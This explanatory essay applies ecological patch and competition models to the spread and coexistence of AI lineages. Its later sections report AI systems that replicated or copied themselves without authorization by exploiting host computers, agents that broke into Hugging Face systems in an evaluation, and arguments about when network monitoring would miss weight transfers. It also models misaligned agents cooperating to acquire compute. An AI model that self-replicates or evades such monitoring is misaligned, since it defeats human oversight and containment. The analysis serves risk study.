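# Spatial Structure, Dispersal Limits and the Competition–Colonization Tradeoff among AI Lineages

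## Exclusion, patches and dispersal in ecology

In ecology, competitive exclusion is the loss of the weaker of two competitors that depend on the same limited resource. Theory readily predicts this outcome, yet many weaker competitors persist in the same region as stronger ones. Space is one of the standard explanations. Habitat comes in patches, and organisms move between them slowly or with losses, so a weaker competitor may survive in patches that its rival does not currently occupy.

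A similar question arises for artificial intelligence. An AI lineage, meaning a model together with the copies and later versions descended from it, needs chips, electricity and users, all of which are limited. It also runs in separate places, such as data centres, personal devices, countries with their own rules and closed networks. Barriers between these places might let many lineages persist, or digital copying might be so easy that the barriers hardly matter. Ecologists did not build their models for software, so most conclusions about AI here are inferences across separate literatures, and their reliability depends on how well the models' assumptions fit the case.

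### Competitive exclusion

Hardin (1960) summarized the idea in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." If two populations that do not interbreed occupy the same niche (roughly, they make their living in the same way) and the same territory, and one multiplies even slightly faster, the slower one eventually disappears.

Hardin's illustration is a savings bank with two depositors, one earning 2 percent compound interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined funds reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, split between the depositors in proportion to their balances. The ceiling represents a habitat's finite food and shelter, and the interest rates represent how fast each species reproduces. Taking the same proportion from both accounts leaves their ratio unchanged, but interest shifts it every year by a factor of 1.0201/1.02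 in favour of the depositor with the higher rate, who ends up with everything.

The wait can be very long, though. If the two depositors start with equal sums, the one with the higher interest rate will hold 99 percent of the money after about 47,000 years. With rates of 3 and 2 percent, it takes about 470 years. So the argument shows who wins, but how long it takes depends on the size of the advantage.

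The argument also requires the two accounts to share one limit. If each depositor has a separate bank with its own two-million limit, the difference in interest doesn't matter, because neither depositor's growth limits the other's, and both stay rich indefinitely. But if the depositor with the higher rate can open an account at the second bank and earn that rate there too, a single penny is enough to eventually displace the other depositor. Separation protects the weaker competitor only if it is complete, or if something else keeps interrupting the takeover.

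Hardin acknowledged that nobody can test the principle by itself. Ecologists count it as confirmation if one species eliminates the other, but if both persist, they look for a difference between the species that everyone had missed. Even controlled experiments are less predictable than the bank example. Thomas Park and his collaborators spent more than a decade putting two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always eliminated the other, but under some fixed conditions the winner varied between trials. The principle is most useful as a baseline. When competitors persist together, either at least one of its conditions has failed or the process has not finished, and ecologists can then investigate which.

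The condition about shared territory is easy to overlook because so many models assume it. Jones (1975) pointed out in *Stability Implications of Dispersal Linked Ecological Models* that most models of population dynamics place every interaction at effectively a single location, although real organisms do not have equal access to all points.

### Huffaker's mites

The early experimental evidence that space matters comes from predators and their prey, which tended to die out when kept together in the laboratory. Jones notes that in the 1930s the Russian ecologist Georgii Gause could sustain a predatory protozoan and its prey only by periodically adding more prey. Carl Huffaker, an entomologist at Berkeley, tried to sustain a predator and its prey without restocking, and reported the results in *Experimental studies on predation* (1958).

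Huffaker studied a mite that feeds on oranges and a second mite that preys on it. He set the oranges in trays, in many trials mixed with rubber balls that offered no food, and covered part of each orange to control how much the prey could eat. According to the textbook account in Macmillan's *Populations of consumers and consumed populations fluctuate in regular cycles*, most trials began with 20 female prey, followed 11 days later by two female predators (both species can reproduce without males). Without predators, the prey population levelled off at between 5,500 and 8,000 mites. Predators, once added, multiplied, wiped out the prey and then starved. Spreading the oranges further apart delayed this outcome but did not prevent it.

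Huffaker eventually sustained both populations by giving the prey an advantage in movement. The predators walk from orange to orange, while the prey can also drift through the air on threads of silk. He laid out 120 oranges, each with a twentieth of its surface exposed, and put a maze of Vaseline barriers between them to slow movement on foot. He added wooden posts for the prey to launch from and a fan to carry them. The populations went through three cycles of growth and decline over eight months. The prey kept dying out on particular oranges but founded new populations on oranges the predators had not yet reached.

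The Vaseline alone doesn't explain why the mites persisted in the successful tray. Another tray had the same 120 oranges but no posts, and its populations peaked once and crashed. Huffaker also started the successful tray differently, with one prey mite on every orange, so several things changed at once. The result supports only the claim that populations persisted longer when barriers held back the predator more than the prey, not that barriers preserve populations in general.

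Later work strengthened the case. In a 1963 follow-up with two colleagues, Huffaker spread the food over three wire shelves in a cabinet, and predator and prey lasted 490 days, until a disease ended the run. When only the amount of food was changed, to three times as much, the system collapsed earlier, at the end of the first crash, apparently because it now produced more predators than the hazards of searching could hold in check. *Metapopulation dynamics of a persisting predator–prey system in the laboratory* (Janssen and colleagues, 1997) reports a cleaner comparison, using mites on bean plants. The system lasted 120 days on a single block of 90 plants, but at least 393 days in both replicates on eight islands of ten plants each, joined by bridges. The divided system had slightly fewer plants, so a larger habitat cannot explain the difference.

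Dividing a system into patches helps it persist only while the patches fluctuate out of sync. If identical patches rise and fall together, the linked system behaves exactly like one patch. *Migration Alone Can Produce Persistence of Host-Parasitoid Models* (1993) takes this as long established. Differences between patches can keep them out of sync, as can low but nonzero migration. Mites on plants fit this pattern. Sabelis, Janssen and colleagues (2005) report in *Global Persistence Despite Local Extinction in Acarine Predator-Prey Systems* that local populations frequently go extinct while the wider system persists.

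None of this applies directly to competitors. A predator that eats all the prey on an orange starves, and the orange becomes safe for prey again. But a superior competitor that displaces its rival from a patch keeps the patch and prospers there. A weaker competitor can therefore persist by moving between patches, as Huffaker's prey did, only if something other than competition keeps emptying them.

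### Levins's patch model

In 1969, the ecologist Richard Levins introduced the simplest model in which patches empty and refill. It covers a single species and tracks only whether each patch is occupied, not how many individuals live there. Two processes change *p*, the fraction of patches that are occupied.

Occupied patches send out colonists. Write *c* for the colonization rate, the rate at which an occupied patch would found new occupied patches if all the others were open to it. In fact only a fraction 1 − *p* of patches are open, and colonists that land in occupied ones add nothing. Each occupied patch therefore founds new ones at rate *c*(1 − *p*), and since a fraction *p* of all patches are doing this, the total gain is *cp*(1 − *p*). Meanwhile occupied patches lose their populations, through fire, disease, bad weather or plain chance, at a local loss rate *m*. That removes *mp*.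 Together:

dp/dt = cp(1 − p) − mp

The landscape is in balance when the right-hand side is zero. Either *p* = 0 and the species is gone, or *c*(1 − *p*) = *m*, which rearranges to

p = 1 − m/c

This second balance exists only if *c* is larger than *m*, meaning that an occupied patch founds more than one successor, on average, before it fails.

If *c* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.1 per year, then *p* = 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, so half the patches are occupied at equilibrium. Colonization then fills 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 of all patches each year, and local losses empty 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. This equilibrium is stable. If only a fifth of the patches are occupied, colonization fills 0.032 of all patches per year while losses empty 0.02, so the species spreads. If four fifths are occupied, colonization still fills 0.032 but losses empty 0.08, so the species declines.

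Each population in this example lasts ten years on average (1/*m*), but the species persists in the landscape as long as the rates hold. Half of the habitable patches are empty at any moment, and a second species might use them. If *c* falls to 0.1, the species dies out everywhere, even though every patch is as habitable as before, because it no longer spreads fast enough to replace its losses. A barrier to movement can therefore endanger a species that lives on impermanent patches, as well as shelter it.

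This clarity depends on strong assumptions. All patches are identical, and each is equally easy to reach from every other. Local populations grow to full size so quickly that the model ignores the time this takes. Losses strike patches independently, and there are so many patches that chance averages out. With ten patches instead of thousands, a run of bad luck could empty all of them even when *c* is comfortably above *m*. A disaster that hit every patch at once would end the species whatever *c* was.

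### Four perspectives on many species

A metacommunity is a set of local communities linked by the dispersal of several species that may interact, whether as competitors or as predator and prey. The relevant case here is competitors. Dispersal means movement from one patch to another, whether or not the newcomer survives. *The metacommunity concept* (Leibold, Holyoak and colleagues, 2004) sorts the existing research into four perspectives, which differ over whether the patches are alike, whether the species are alike, and how much dispersal there is.

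*Patch dynamics* extends Levins's metapopulation model to several species. Patches are identical, and colonists resettle those where local populations have gone extinct. Dispersal is limited, so some suitable patches always lack some of the species. No patch favours the weaker competitor, so it can persist only if it has a compensating advantage, which in the standard two-species model is faster colonization.

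In *species sorting*, different patches favour different competitors. Species move enough to reach the patches that suit them and to follow changing conditions, but too little for movement to alter their numbers once they are there. Pond plankton appear to be a good example. Leibold and colleagues describe ponds that strongly resist invasion by new species unless disturbed, and whose mix of species closely matches local conditions. Even unusually heavy immigration from other kinds of pond changes that mix little. A weaker competitor does not need to arrive first to persist, because it is weaker only in some patches.

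*Mass effects* arise when patches differ and movement is strong enough to change local numbers. A species can then live where it would otherwise lose, because immigrants from a favourable patch (a source) replenish its population in an unfavourable one (a sink). If a sink population shrinks by 20 percent a year and receives ten immigrants a year, it settles at 50 individuals, where yearly losses equal immigration. If immigration stops, about five are left after ten years. A count alone would make such a population look established, even though it depends entirely on immigration. Experiments with moss growing on stones are consistent with this, since fewer species of tiny arthropods disappeared from moss patches joined by corridors. This seems to conflict with the effect of the Vaseline barriers in Huffaker's tray, but the population there persisted by escaping its predator, while the one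 in the moss depended on immigrants.

*Neutral dynamics* assumes that all species are equal in competitive ability, movement and fitness, that all patches are alike, and that numbers drift at random. Drift slowly eliminates all but one species unless new ones arise or arrive from outside. Few ecologists would take exact equality literally, and the perspective serves partly as a null hypothesis. Two nearly equal species can persist together for a long time before one is lost, so researchers should check for this before crediting a barrier or a tradeoff with keeping both alive.

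Leibold and colleagues wrote in 2004 that a synthesis of the four perspectives on metacommunities was not yet at hand, and they doubted that all the species in any real metacommunity would fit just one. Their account of the assumptions still shows how the four are related. Species sorting and mass effects both assume that patches differ, and species sorting gradually becomes mass effects as movement between patches increases. Patch dynamics assumes identical patches and a tradeoff between competing and dispersing. The neutral perspective assumes that both the patches and the species are identical.

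A tradeoff of this sort is an assumption about the species, not a product of the landscape. Leibold and colleagues stress that if the species in a region have never evolved a tradeoff between competing and dispersing, they will not coexist as patch dynamics predicts, however often patches empty and refill. Species sorting likewise fails in a varied landscape if one species is best in every part of it.

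### Local and regional coexistence

Two competitors coexist locally if they persist together in one patch, and regionally if both persist somewhere in the landscape, even if they never share a patch for long. Regional coexistence is the weaker condition and the one that space most easily provides. In a patch-dynamic landscape, the stronger species may take over every patch it reaches while the weaker survives in patches the stronger has not yet reached. Under strict species sorting, each species completely excludes the other from its own kind of patch, but both persist in the region.

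Mass effects can also produce local coexistence, since immigration maintains a species in a patch where it is the weaker competitor, but only while it is the stronger competitor somewhere else. Leibold and colleagues describe the species in such a system as locally different and regionally similar, because each does badly in some patches and makes up for it in others. Very high movement between patches ends this coexistence by making them behave as one patch.

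Whether a case counts as local or regional depends on where the patch boundary is drawn, and ecologists draw it differently. Some use the patch model for whole populations on separate islands. Others apply the same equations to a single meadow, where each patch is a spot big enough for one plant and the local loss rate becomes the death rate of individuals. Coexistence across these spots is regional if each spot is a patch, but local if the whole meadow is one patch. The boundary can also differ between species in the same system. In a district with many lakes, each lake may hold a fairly isolated population of fish, while the birds that eat the fish use several lakes as one hunting ground.

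## What a patch, a copy and a move are for an AI lineage

Where to draw the boundary matters even more for software than for fish and birds, because an AI lineage can be present in a place if copies run there or if people there use copies that run elsewhere. This ambiguity did not arise in the patch models, so applying their terms to AI takes judgement, and every definition fits some cases badly.

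### Sites and markets

A patch for an AI lineage can be a site or a market. A site is a place where copies run, such as a data centre, a hospital's private server or a phone, and lineages compete there for chips, memory and electricity. A market is a group of users whom lineages compete to serve, such as the consumers of one country or the departments of one government. The locations of sites are a poor guide to how markets are divided, and vice versa.

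Suppose three countries have equal numbers of users. Lineage A runs in a single data centre in the first country and serves 80 percent of the users in each of the three. Lineage B serves the rest from one data centre in each country. B occupies three times as many sites as A, but A dominates all three markets, including two where it has no copy. A fire at A's data centre would remove it from all three markets at once, whereas a fire at one of B's would remove B from only one. Levins's assumption of independent losses is therefore false for A's markets. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, build their growth model on a similar observation, that the copies of a lineage share weights and infrastructure and can fail together.

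Money links the two landscapes. Revenue from users pays for chips, so a lineage that loses its markets usually loses its sites later.

Both kinds of patch can hold several lineages at once, whereas a patch in Levins's model is either occupied or empty. A commercial data centre can run rival models side by side, and many people use more than one chatbot. One remedy is to define smaller patches, as ecologists do when they treat a meadow as a set of spots that each hold one plant. The AI equivalent would be one chip at one moment, or one task that a customer hands over. Larger patches are more useful for questions about national borders, and the quantity to track is then each lineage's share of a patch.

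Sites also differ in what they can hold. The largest models do not fit on a phone, so small models may be the only ones that run there. That would be species sorting, but it protects a small model only from competition for sites, because the phone's owner can still send questions to a large model in a data centre whenever the phone has a connection.

### Copies and lineages

A model's weights are the numbers it acquired in training. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count only active systems as members of a population, so copying weights adds no member until a working system results. This makes sense where lineages compete for chips, since a stored file uses none. But stored weights resemble seeds in the soil, because they can restart a lineage years after the last running copy has stopped. A widely downloaded open-weight model may therefore never disappear completely,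 so persistence in that sense is easy to achieve. A harder test is whether a lineage keeps running somewhere, with people who use it.

Deciding where a lineage ends also takes some care. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, and finds that members of a family resemble each other significantly. A model made by fine-tuning, which means training existing weights further, has one clear parent, while a model made by merging the weights of several models has more than one.

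Distillation, in which developers train a student model on a teacher model's outputs, is harder to classify. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) counts distilled successors as descendants, alongside models that inherit weights directly. That seems right when a company distils its own large model into a small one. It is less convincing when a company trains an existing model of its own on a rival's outputs, because the student then gets its weights from one lineage and some of its abilities from another. We can keep the count of AI lineages workable by assigning a student that starts from existing weights to the lineage those weights came from, just as we don't reclassify bacteria each time they pick up genes from another strain.

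Separated branches can sometimes rejoin. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, found that related models lose the ability to merge when they have learned conflicting conventions, not when they have merely drifted apart. So two versions of an open-weight model might still be merged after a year in separate closed networks.

### Three kinds of movement

Copying weights to a new site is the closest match to dispersal in ecology. Once the copy is running there, it can carry on even if the original site shuts down. A newly arrived copy still needs chips, power, an operator and users before it is established.

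Hosted access means that people use a model over a network while its weights stay with the provider. The lineage can compete in a distant market without dispersing to any site there, much as birds can nest at one lake and hunt over several. A local lineage can therefore lose its customers, and then the revenue that pays for its chips, to a rival whose weights are stored elsewhere. Hosted access is also easy to reverse, because the model disappears from a market as soon as the connection closes and leaves no weights there that could be used to restart it. A sink population, by contrast, dwindles gradually once immigration stops.

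Distillation can transfer abilities without moving a population. It could help or hinder coexistence. A weaker lineage that learns from a stronger one narrows the gap between them, and Hardin's bank shows how much a narrower gap can delay exclusion. But the two lineages also become more alike, so both may survive with less variety between them. Hosted access makes distillation easier, since anyone who can query a model can collect its outputs.

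The three kinds of movement need different things, so different barriers stop them. The entries here are deductions from how each kind works and do not cover theft or evasion.

| Barrier | Copying weights | Hosted access | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps the weights secret | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| The destination lacks suitable chips | Prevents large copies from running | No effect | Limits the size of student that can run there |
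| A government blocks the provider's service | No effect on weights already public | Stops it | Slows it, but outputs collected abroad can still come in |
| The provider limits accounts and bulk queries | No effect | Restricts some users | Slows it |
| An air gap cuts the site off from all networks | Stops transfer by network, but not on a disk that someone carries in | Stops it from outside | Stops live queries, but not a dataset that someone carries in |
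| A law forbids use of the model | Stops lawful use | Stops lawful use | Depends on whether the law covers students |

None of these barriers reliably closes all three routes. A country may have too few chips to run a foreign model while its domestic industry still faces full competition from that model, because a chip shortage doesn't prevent hosted access. If a country blocks foreign services, the same lineages may still run inside its borders as open weights. A barrier shelters a weaker lineage only if it blocks whichever routes would bring a stronger one to the weaker lineage's users.

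### Local loss and displacement

Local loss occurs when a lineage disappears from a patch for a reason other than competition. The developer may retire a model without releasing a successor, an operator may shut down the server or replace the system with ordinary software, or a regulator may withdraw a licence. Displacement occurs when a rival takes the compute or the customers. Only local loss leaves a vacancy that a weaker competitor can fill.

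Displacement can look the same from outside as a local loss followed by colonization. If a bank drops one model and adopts another in the same week, this is displacement if the bank switched because the second model was better, but a local loss followed by colonization if the first model's developer had discontinued it. A practical test is whether the bank would have kept the first model had the second not existed.

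When a developer upgrades a model, the version changes but the lineage keeps the patch, much as a territory passes from parent to offspring. With hosted access, the change can reach every customer on the same day. Organisations that run downloaded weights can keep the old version for as long as they like, so they drop it at different times, which is closer to the independent losses that Levins assumed.

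### Who does the copying

In Levins's model each occupied patch sends out colonists. A server that runs an AI model usually sends out none. An engineer, or a deployment system that an engineer set up, fetches the weights from the developer or a public repository. The number of new sites then depends less on how many sites already run the model than on what happens at the centre. Ecologists have a variant of the equation for this arrangement, in which every island receives colonists from one mainland. If *s* is the rate at which the mainland fills each empty patch,

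dp/dt = s(1 − p) − mp

and occupancy settles at *p* = *s*/(*s* + *m*). With *s* = 0.05 and *m* = 0.1 per year, a third of the sites run the model. In Levins's own equation, a colonization rate of 0.05 against the same losses would mean extinction. A lineage with a central supplier is therefore hard to lose through bad luck at individual sites. It is much easier to lose through a decision. If the supplier stops and nobody else passes the weights on, *s* falls to zero and occupancy halves about every seven years.

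The original form of Levins's model would apply again to a system that copied itself from server to server. Researchers disagree about how close AI is to that point. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish "breeder" settings, where people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" settings, where selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Developers who generate many variants of a system and keep the best performers are breeders. Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, was a confined ecosystem.

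The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that AI is domesticated. *The Selfish Machine* (2025), which he wrote with Simon Friederich, argued that selection by people who want obedient systems need not produce selfish ones, though it agreed that AI that "went feral" and reproduced without supervision could be a grave danger. Müller and colleagues answered that this argument assumes central control, whereas anyone can cheaply copy and modify open weights, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions succeed. Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) that this is still only a "decentralized multi-breeder scenario". Thousands of people with different aims bred dogs and medieval crops, and produced many breeds.

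Boudry's argument about whether AI will become selfish also bears on coexistence. If buyers want different things, their choices can sustain different lineages, just as varied patches sustain different species. Having many buyers who all want the same thing does not help the weaker lineages.

The other main disagreement is over whether breeding keeps AI controllable. Müller and colleagues point out that farmers selected animals for traits such as coat colour that had no bearing on human control, while developers select AI for the cognitive ability that may undermine it. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak, since being good at chess doesn't enable a program to operate other computers. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), add that breeders can judge complex AI only by its outward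 behaviour, so their tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without an explicit prompt, and copied themselves without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in their host computers. They acknowledge that this behaviour did not evolve, but argue that it makes a shift to the ecosystem setting possible.

Boudry was not persuaded, noting in *What Does AI Want?* (2026) that breeders judged dogs by outward traits for millennia without understanding their genetics. But he endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides agree on that policy.

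For now, the breeder setting describes most movement. Firms decide where to offer their models, states decide what to admit, and users decide what to download. There are exceptions. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 AI agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems. The agents crossed a boundary that people had meant to keep closed, although breaking into a system is different from reproducing there.

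Sorting such cases into just the two settings may be too crude. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes assessing five properties of an AI system and its surroundings, namely whether it can create new instances, pass on changes, generate variation, undergo selection, and act on its environment through tools such as cloud services. The first and last are directly relevant to dispersal. A system could have the other three, and evolve quickly, while its owner still chose every site where it ran.

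Barriers work differently in the two settings. When people choose the moves, colonization rates depend on prices, laws and business strategy, and can change abruptly. A government can close a market to a foreign lineage and reopen it after a trade deal. The barrier lasts as long as someone wants it to, and a weak lineage may survive because a buyer prefers it for reasons unrelated to performance. In an ecosystem setting, the ability to move would itself be under selection. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect containment to antibiotics, which favour the bacteria that resist them. Copies that got past a barrier would leave more descendants, so a barrier that leaked slightly at first would tend to leak more over time. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), a release from Szathmáry's institute, calls for complete, centralized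 human control of AI reproduction. Under such a policy, people would decide every weight transfer, but the central authority would still have to decide how many lineages to let spread.

### What recent population models leave out

Several recent papers apply population models to AI, but space plays little part in them. Crawley and Tanaka follow the size of a single population. In Gilestro's framework, "immigration" means real data that enters a model's training, and the connections run between generations. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from population and ecosystem models in theoretical ecology. Its abstract mentions neither patches nor movement.

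The most explicit treatment of lineages is by Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. In this model AI programs design their successors, and people decide how much compute each program's descendants receive. That amount is the program's fitness, *f*. If *Q*ₙₘ is the probability that program *m* designs program *n*, and *y*ₘ(*t*) is the abundance of *m* in generation *t*, then

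yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

Each program's compute goes to its descendants in proportion to how likely it is to design them. A lineage is a program and all its descendants, and its "lineage exponent" is its long-run average growth factor per generation. If one lineage has a higher exponent than all other programs taken together, its share of the population approaches 100 percent.

Harris also proves a result that resembles competitive exclusion. It assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy that only reproduces itself. Under these assumptions, almost the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness any reachable design can have.

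All of this happens in one population. Programs have no location, so they don't move and their fitness doesn't vary from place to place. Harris does use the word "immigration", but for programs that have a trait their parents lacked. Harris also acknowledges leaving out communication between AIs, strategic interaction between lineages and the merging of codebases.

Harris's definition of dying out also matters here, because it is based on a lineage's share of the population. Suppose two lineages start at the same size, and one doubles every generation while the other grows by half. After ten generations the slower lineage has about 5 percent of the population, and its share keeps falling towards zero. By Harris's definition it is dying out, although it is 58 times as large as when it began. A lineage that ran securely on a fixed set of chips in a closed network, while AI grew without limit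 everywhere else, would also count as dying out, even though that kind of survival is what ecologists would look for in a refuge.

Adding space to the model would take three changes. Abundance and fitness would need to vary by place, so a program could do well in one country and badly in another. A second set of probabilities would govern movement between places, with zeros for closed borders. And each place would need its own limit on compute, for the same reason that Hardin's slower depositor needed a separate bank. If a place received no programs from outside, Harris's results would still imply an advantage for the fittest lineage, but only among those already there.

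## The cost of moving weights and setting up a copy

A spatial version of Harris's model would need a probability for every move between places. For a copy of an AI model, that probability depends on transport, which means moving the weights to a new site, and then on establishment, which means securing the chips, power, staff and users the copy needs to keep running. The costs of the two steps differ by a factor of thousands, so it helps to estimate them separately.

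### Transport

The time a transfer takes is the size of the file in bits divided by the bandwidth of the connection:

time = (parameters × bits per parameter) / bandwidth

A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each is 1 terabyte of data, which takes 2.2 hours to transfer at 1 gigabit per second. A 27-billion-parameter model at the same precision takes 3.6 minutes. At 10 gigabits per second, the larger model takes about 13 minutes and the smaller one about 22 seconds.

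Anyone can download models of both sizes. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a model that matches the larger example. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* covers a model for the smaller one, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A version stored at 4 bits per parameter is about 17 gigabytes, more than the 13.5 the formula gives, probably because some of the weights are kept at higher precision. Transferring it at 1 gigabit per second takes a little over two minutes.

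Some open-weight models are larger still. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's description of the model it released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each. The weights are therefore at least 1.4 terabytes and take at least 3.1 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second. An AI-written blog post, *2.8 Trillion Parameters And No Partnership Label* (Hermes, 2026), reports that the successor released in November, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the same size.

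Cloud companies often charge for data that leaves their networks. At an assumed 10 cents per gigabyte, sending Kimi K3 would cost about $140 and sending the small Qwen model $1.70. Real prices vary with the provider and route, but they would have to be hundreds or thousands of times higher to change the comparison with hardware costs.

### Hardware, power and staff

A model's weights have to fit in the fast memory of the chips that run it, with room left for the text it is processing. Tom's Hardware tested the 17-gigabyte Qwen model on a single graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, which leaves about 15 gigabytes for everything else. According to the article, a model that fits on a card can still be too slow for real work or have too little room for long documents, so comparing file size with memory is not enough to tell whether it will be useful.

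Kimi K3 needs a large server. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the team behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models, recommends eight Nvidia B300 chips or eight comparable AMD chips. The model barely fits on a single server with eight B300s, and it needs at least 16 of Nvidia's previous type of chip, the B200.

The design of Kimi K3 reduces the computation needed to run a copy more than the memory needed to set one up. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its parameters sit in separate blocks and each token (a word or part of a word) passes through only a few of them. Each token uses 16 of the 896 blocks and 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters. But the next token may need different blocks, so the operator has to keep all of them loaded.

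The smallest workable installation may also be too small to compete. Hermes reports that Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more chips for this generation of models. A site with eight chips could run a copy, but it would serve fewer people at once, and each answer would probably cost more.

The table compares the two models. The transfer fee, the electricity price (10 cents per kilowatt-hour), the price of the graphics card and the power draws (0.6 and 14 kilowatts) are assumptions. *The Next Ecology*, a 2026 forum post about self-replicating AI, gives the million dollars as a rough figure for a frontier model.

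| | Qwen 3.8 27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of weights at 4 bits | 17 gigabytes | At least 1.4 terabytes |
| Transfer time at 1 gigabit per second | 2.3 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| Transfer fee | $1.70 | $140 |
| Hardware for one copy | One graphics card | 8 B300 or 16 B200 chips |
| Price of hardware | About $3,000 | About $1 million |
| Electricity for a year of constant use | About $500 | About $12,000 |

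On these figures, the hardware for the large model costs about 7,000 times as much as the transfer. The transfer would have to cost more than $700 per gigabyte to match it. Renting chips by the hour avoids the upfront cost, but the operator pays rent for as long as the copy runs and pays for the transfer only once.

Staff costs, by contrast, don't grow in step with the number of copies. A hobbyist can look after one graphics card in the evenings, but a company that serves customers needs someone on call whether it has one server or twenty. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year and each server earns $50,000 a year after its own costs, the company loses money with three servers and makes money with five.

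### Which step limits spread

Establishment clearly costs more than transfer, and for the largest models that cost limits how many new sites can open. It does not necessarily protect weaker lineages, because chips are largely interchangeable between lineages and a server that runs one large model can usually run another of similar size. A stronger rival moving into an existing site therefore avoids the million-dollar cost of a new one and needs only the transfer, some engineering work and the operator's consent.

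Hardware costs therefore limit how many copies exist much more than which lineage they belong to. Installing new hardware, the equivalent of colonizing bare ground, is slow and expensive, but replacing one lineage with another on existing hardware can take an afternoon. Hardware gives a weaker lineage some protection only where the installed chips suit it but not its rival, as with small models on phones or in countries with different chips.

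*The Next Ecology* argues that hardware also currently keeps AI systems from spreading on their own, since even a large group of agents would struggle to obtain a million-dollar cluster. Its author expects that barrier to fall, and suspects that self-replicating weights will appear by the end of 2027. The barrier is already much lower for smaller models. Min's *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* reports that a controlled laboratory test in May 2026 produced working copies of an open-weight model in several countries, one after another.

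Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that some security experts think the transfer itself would expose such copying, because moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, adds that the most powerful models currently need too many resources to replicate themselves. The argument about traffic is persuasive for a terabyte-sized model on a closely monitored network. It is weaker for a 17-gigabyte file, which is no bigger than many video games, and it fails if nobody monitors the network. It doesn't apply to copying that the site's owner has approved, which accounts for most movement of AI lineages today.

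### A threshold from cooperation

So far each copy has stood or fallen alone. If copies help each other to become established, the size of the group matters as well. Crawley and Tanaka modelled this for a population of misaligned AI agents that try to acquire computing resources and add further agents. The number of active systems, or units, is *N*, and in each interval of time it grows by

N × (κp(N) − μ)

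Here *p*(*N*) is the probability that a joint attempt by *N* units to add more units succeeds, κ is the average number of units that a successful attempt adds per existing unit, and μ is the fraction of units lost in the interval, for instance because someone shuts them down. The expression in brackets is the growth per unit. The population grows if *p*(*N*) is larger than μ/κ and shrinks if it is smaller.

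If the units work independently, each has the same chance of success however many others there are. Growth per unit is then the same for ten units as for ten thousand, so there is no critical size. Whether the population grows depends on how capable each unit is.

Cooperation changes this because larger groups succeed more often. Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through many possible sequences of steps, which units can divide among themselves while they pool what they find. If a group of size *N*₀ succeeds with probability *p*₀, then

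p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

where β measures how much the group gains from extra members. In their example, 16 units succeed 10 percent of the time, the population needs a success rate of 20 percent to hold steady, and β is 0.035. Each doubling of the population then cuts the probability of failure by only about 2.4 percent of its value. It takes almost five doublings to get from 16 units to the critical size,

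16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463

Below about 463 units the population declines, and above it the population grows, although no individual unit has become more capable.

Ecologists call such a critical size an Allee threshold, after Warder Clyde Allee. In 1932, he and a colleague found that goldfish in a group outlived isolated ones. A threshold can arise whenever a population is so small that its members do badly, for example because they can't find mates or defend themselves.

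The figure of 463 is illustrative and depends heavily on the assumptions. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's variants, useful work grows more slowly than the number of units because they duplicate effort or spend time coordinating, and the threshold rises to 1,714. In another, large groups lose so much work to coordination that the population grows only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 units. Crawley and Tanaka also estimated β from published OpenAI results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a benchmark of software exploits, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069. In the example, the lowest value gives a threshold of about 1,800 and the highest gives about 90. Each estimate rests on three data points, and the benchmark does not measure whether agents can add units to a population.

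Two further assumptions favour growth. The model treats κ as constant, so chips and other resources never run short, and it treats μ as constant, so a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge both limits and do not claim that any present population is near a threshold. They do point to a gap in testing, since OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem but has published multi-agent results on cybersecurity tasks for at most 16 agents.

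The model has no geography, but its equations imply that barriers between groups can make a population die out. With the main example's numbers, and with κ set to 1 and μ to 0.2, a single cooperating group of 1,000 units succeeds about 22 percent of the time and grows by about 2 percent per interval. If the same units, with the same abilities, are split into four isolated groups of 250, they succeed about 18 percent of the time. Each group then shrinks by nearly 2 percent per interval at first, and faster as it gets smaller, until it dies out.

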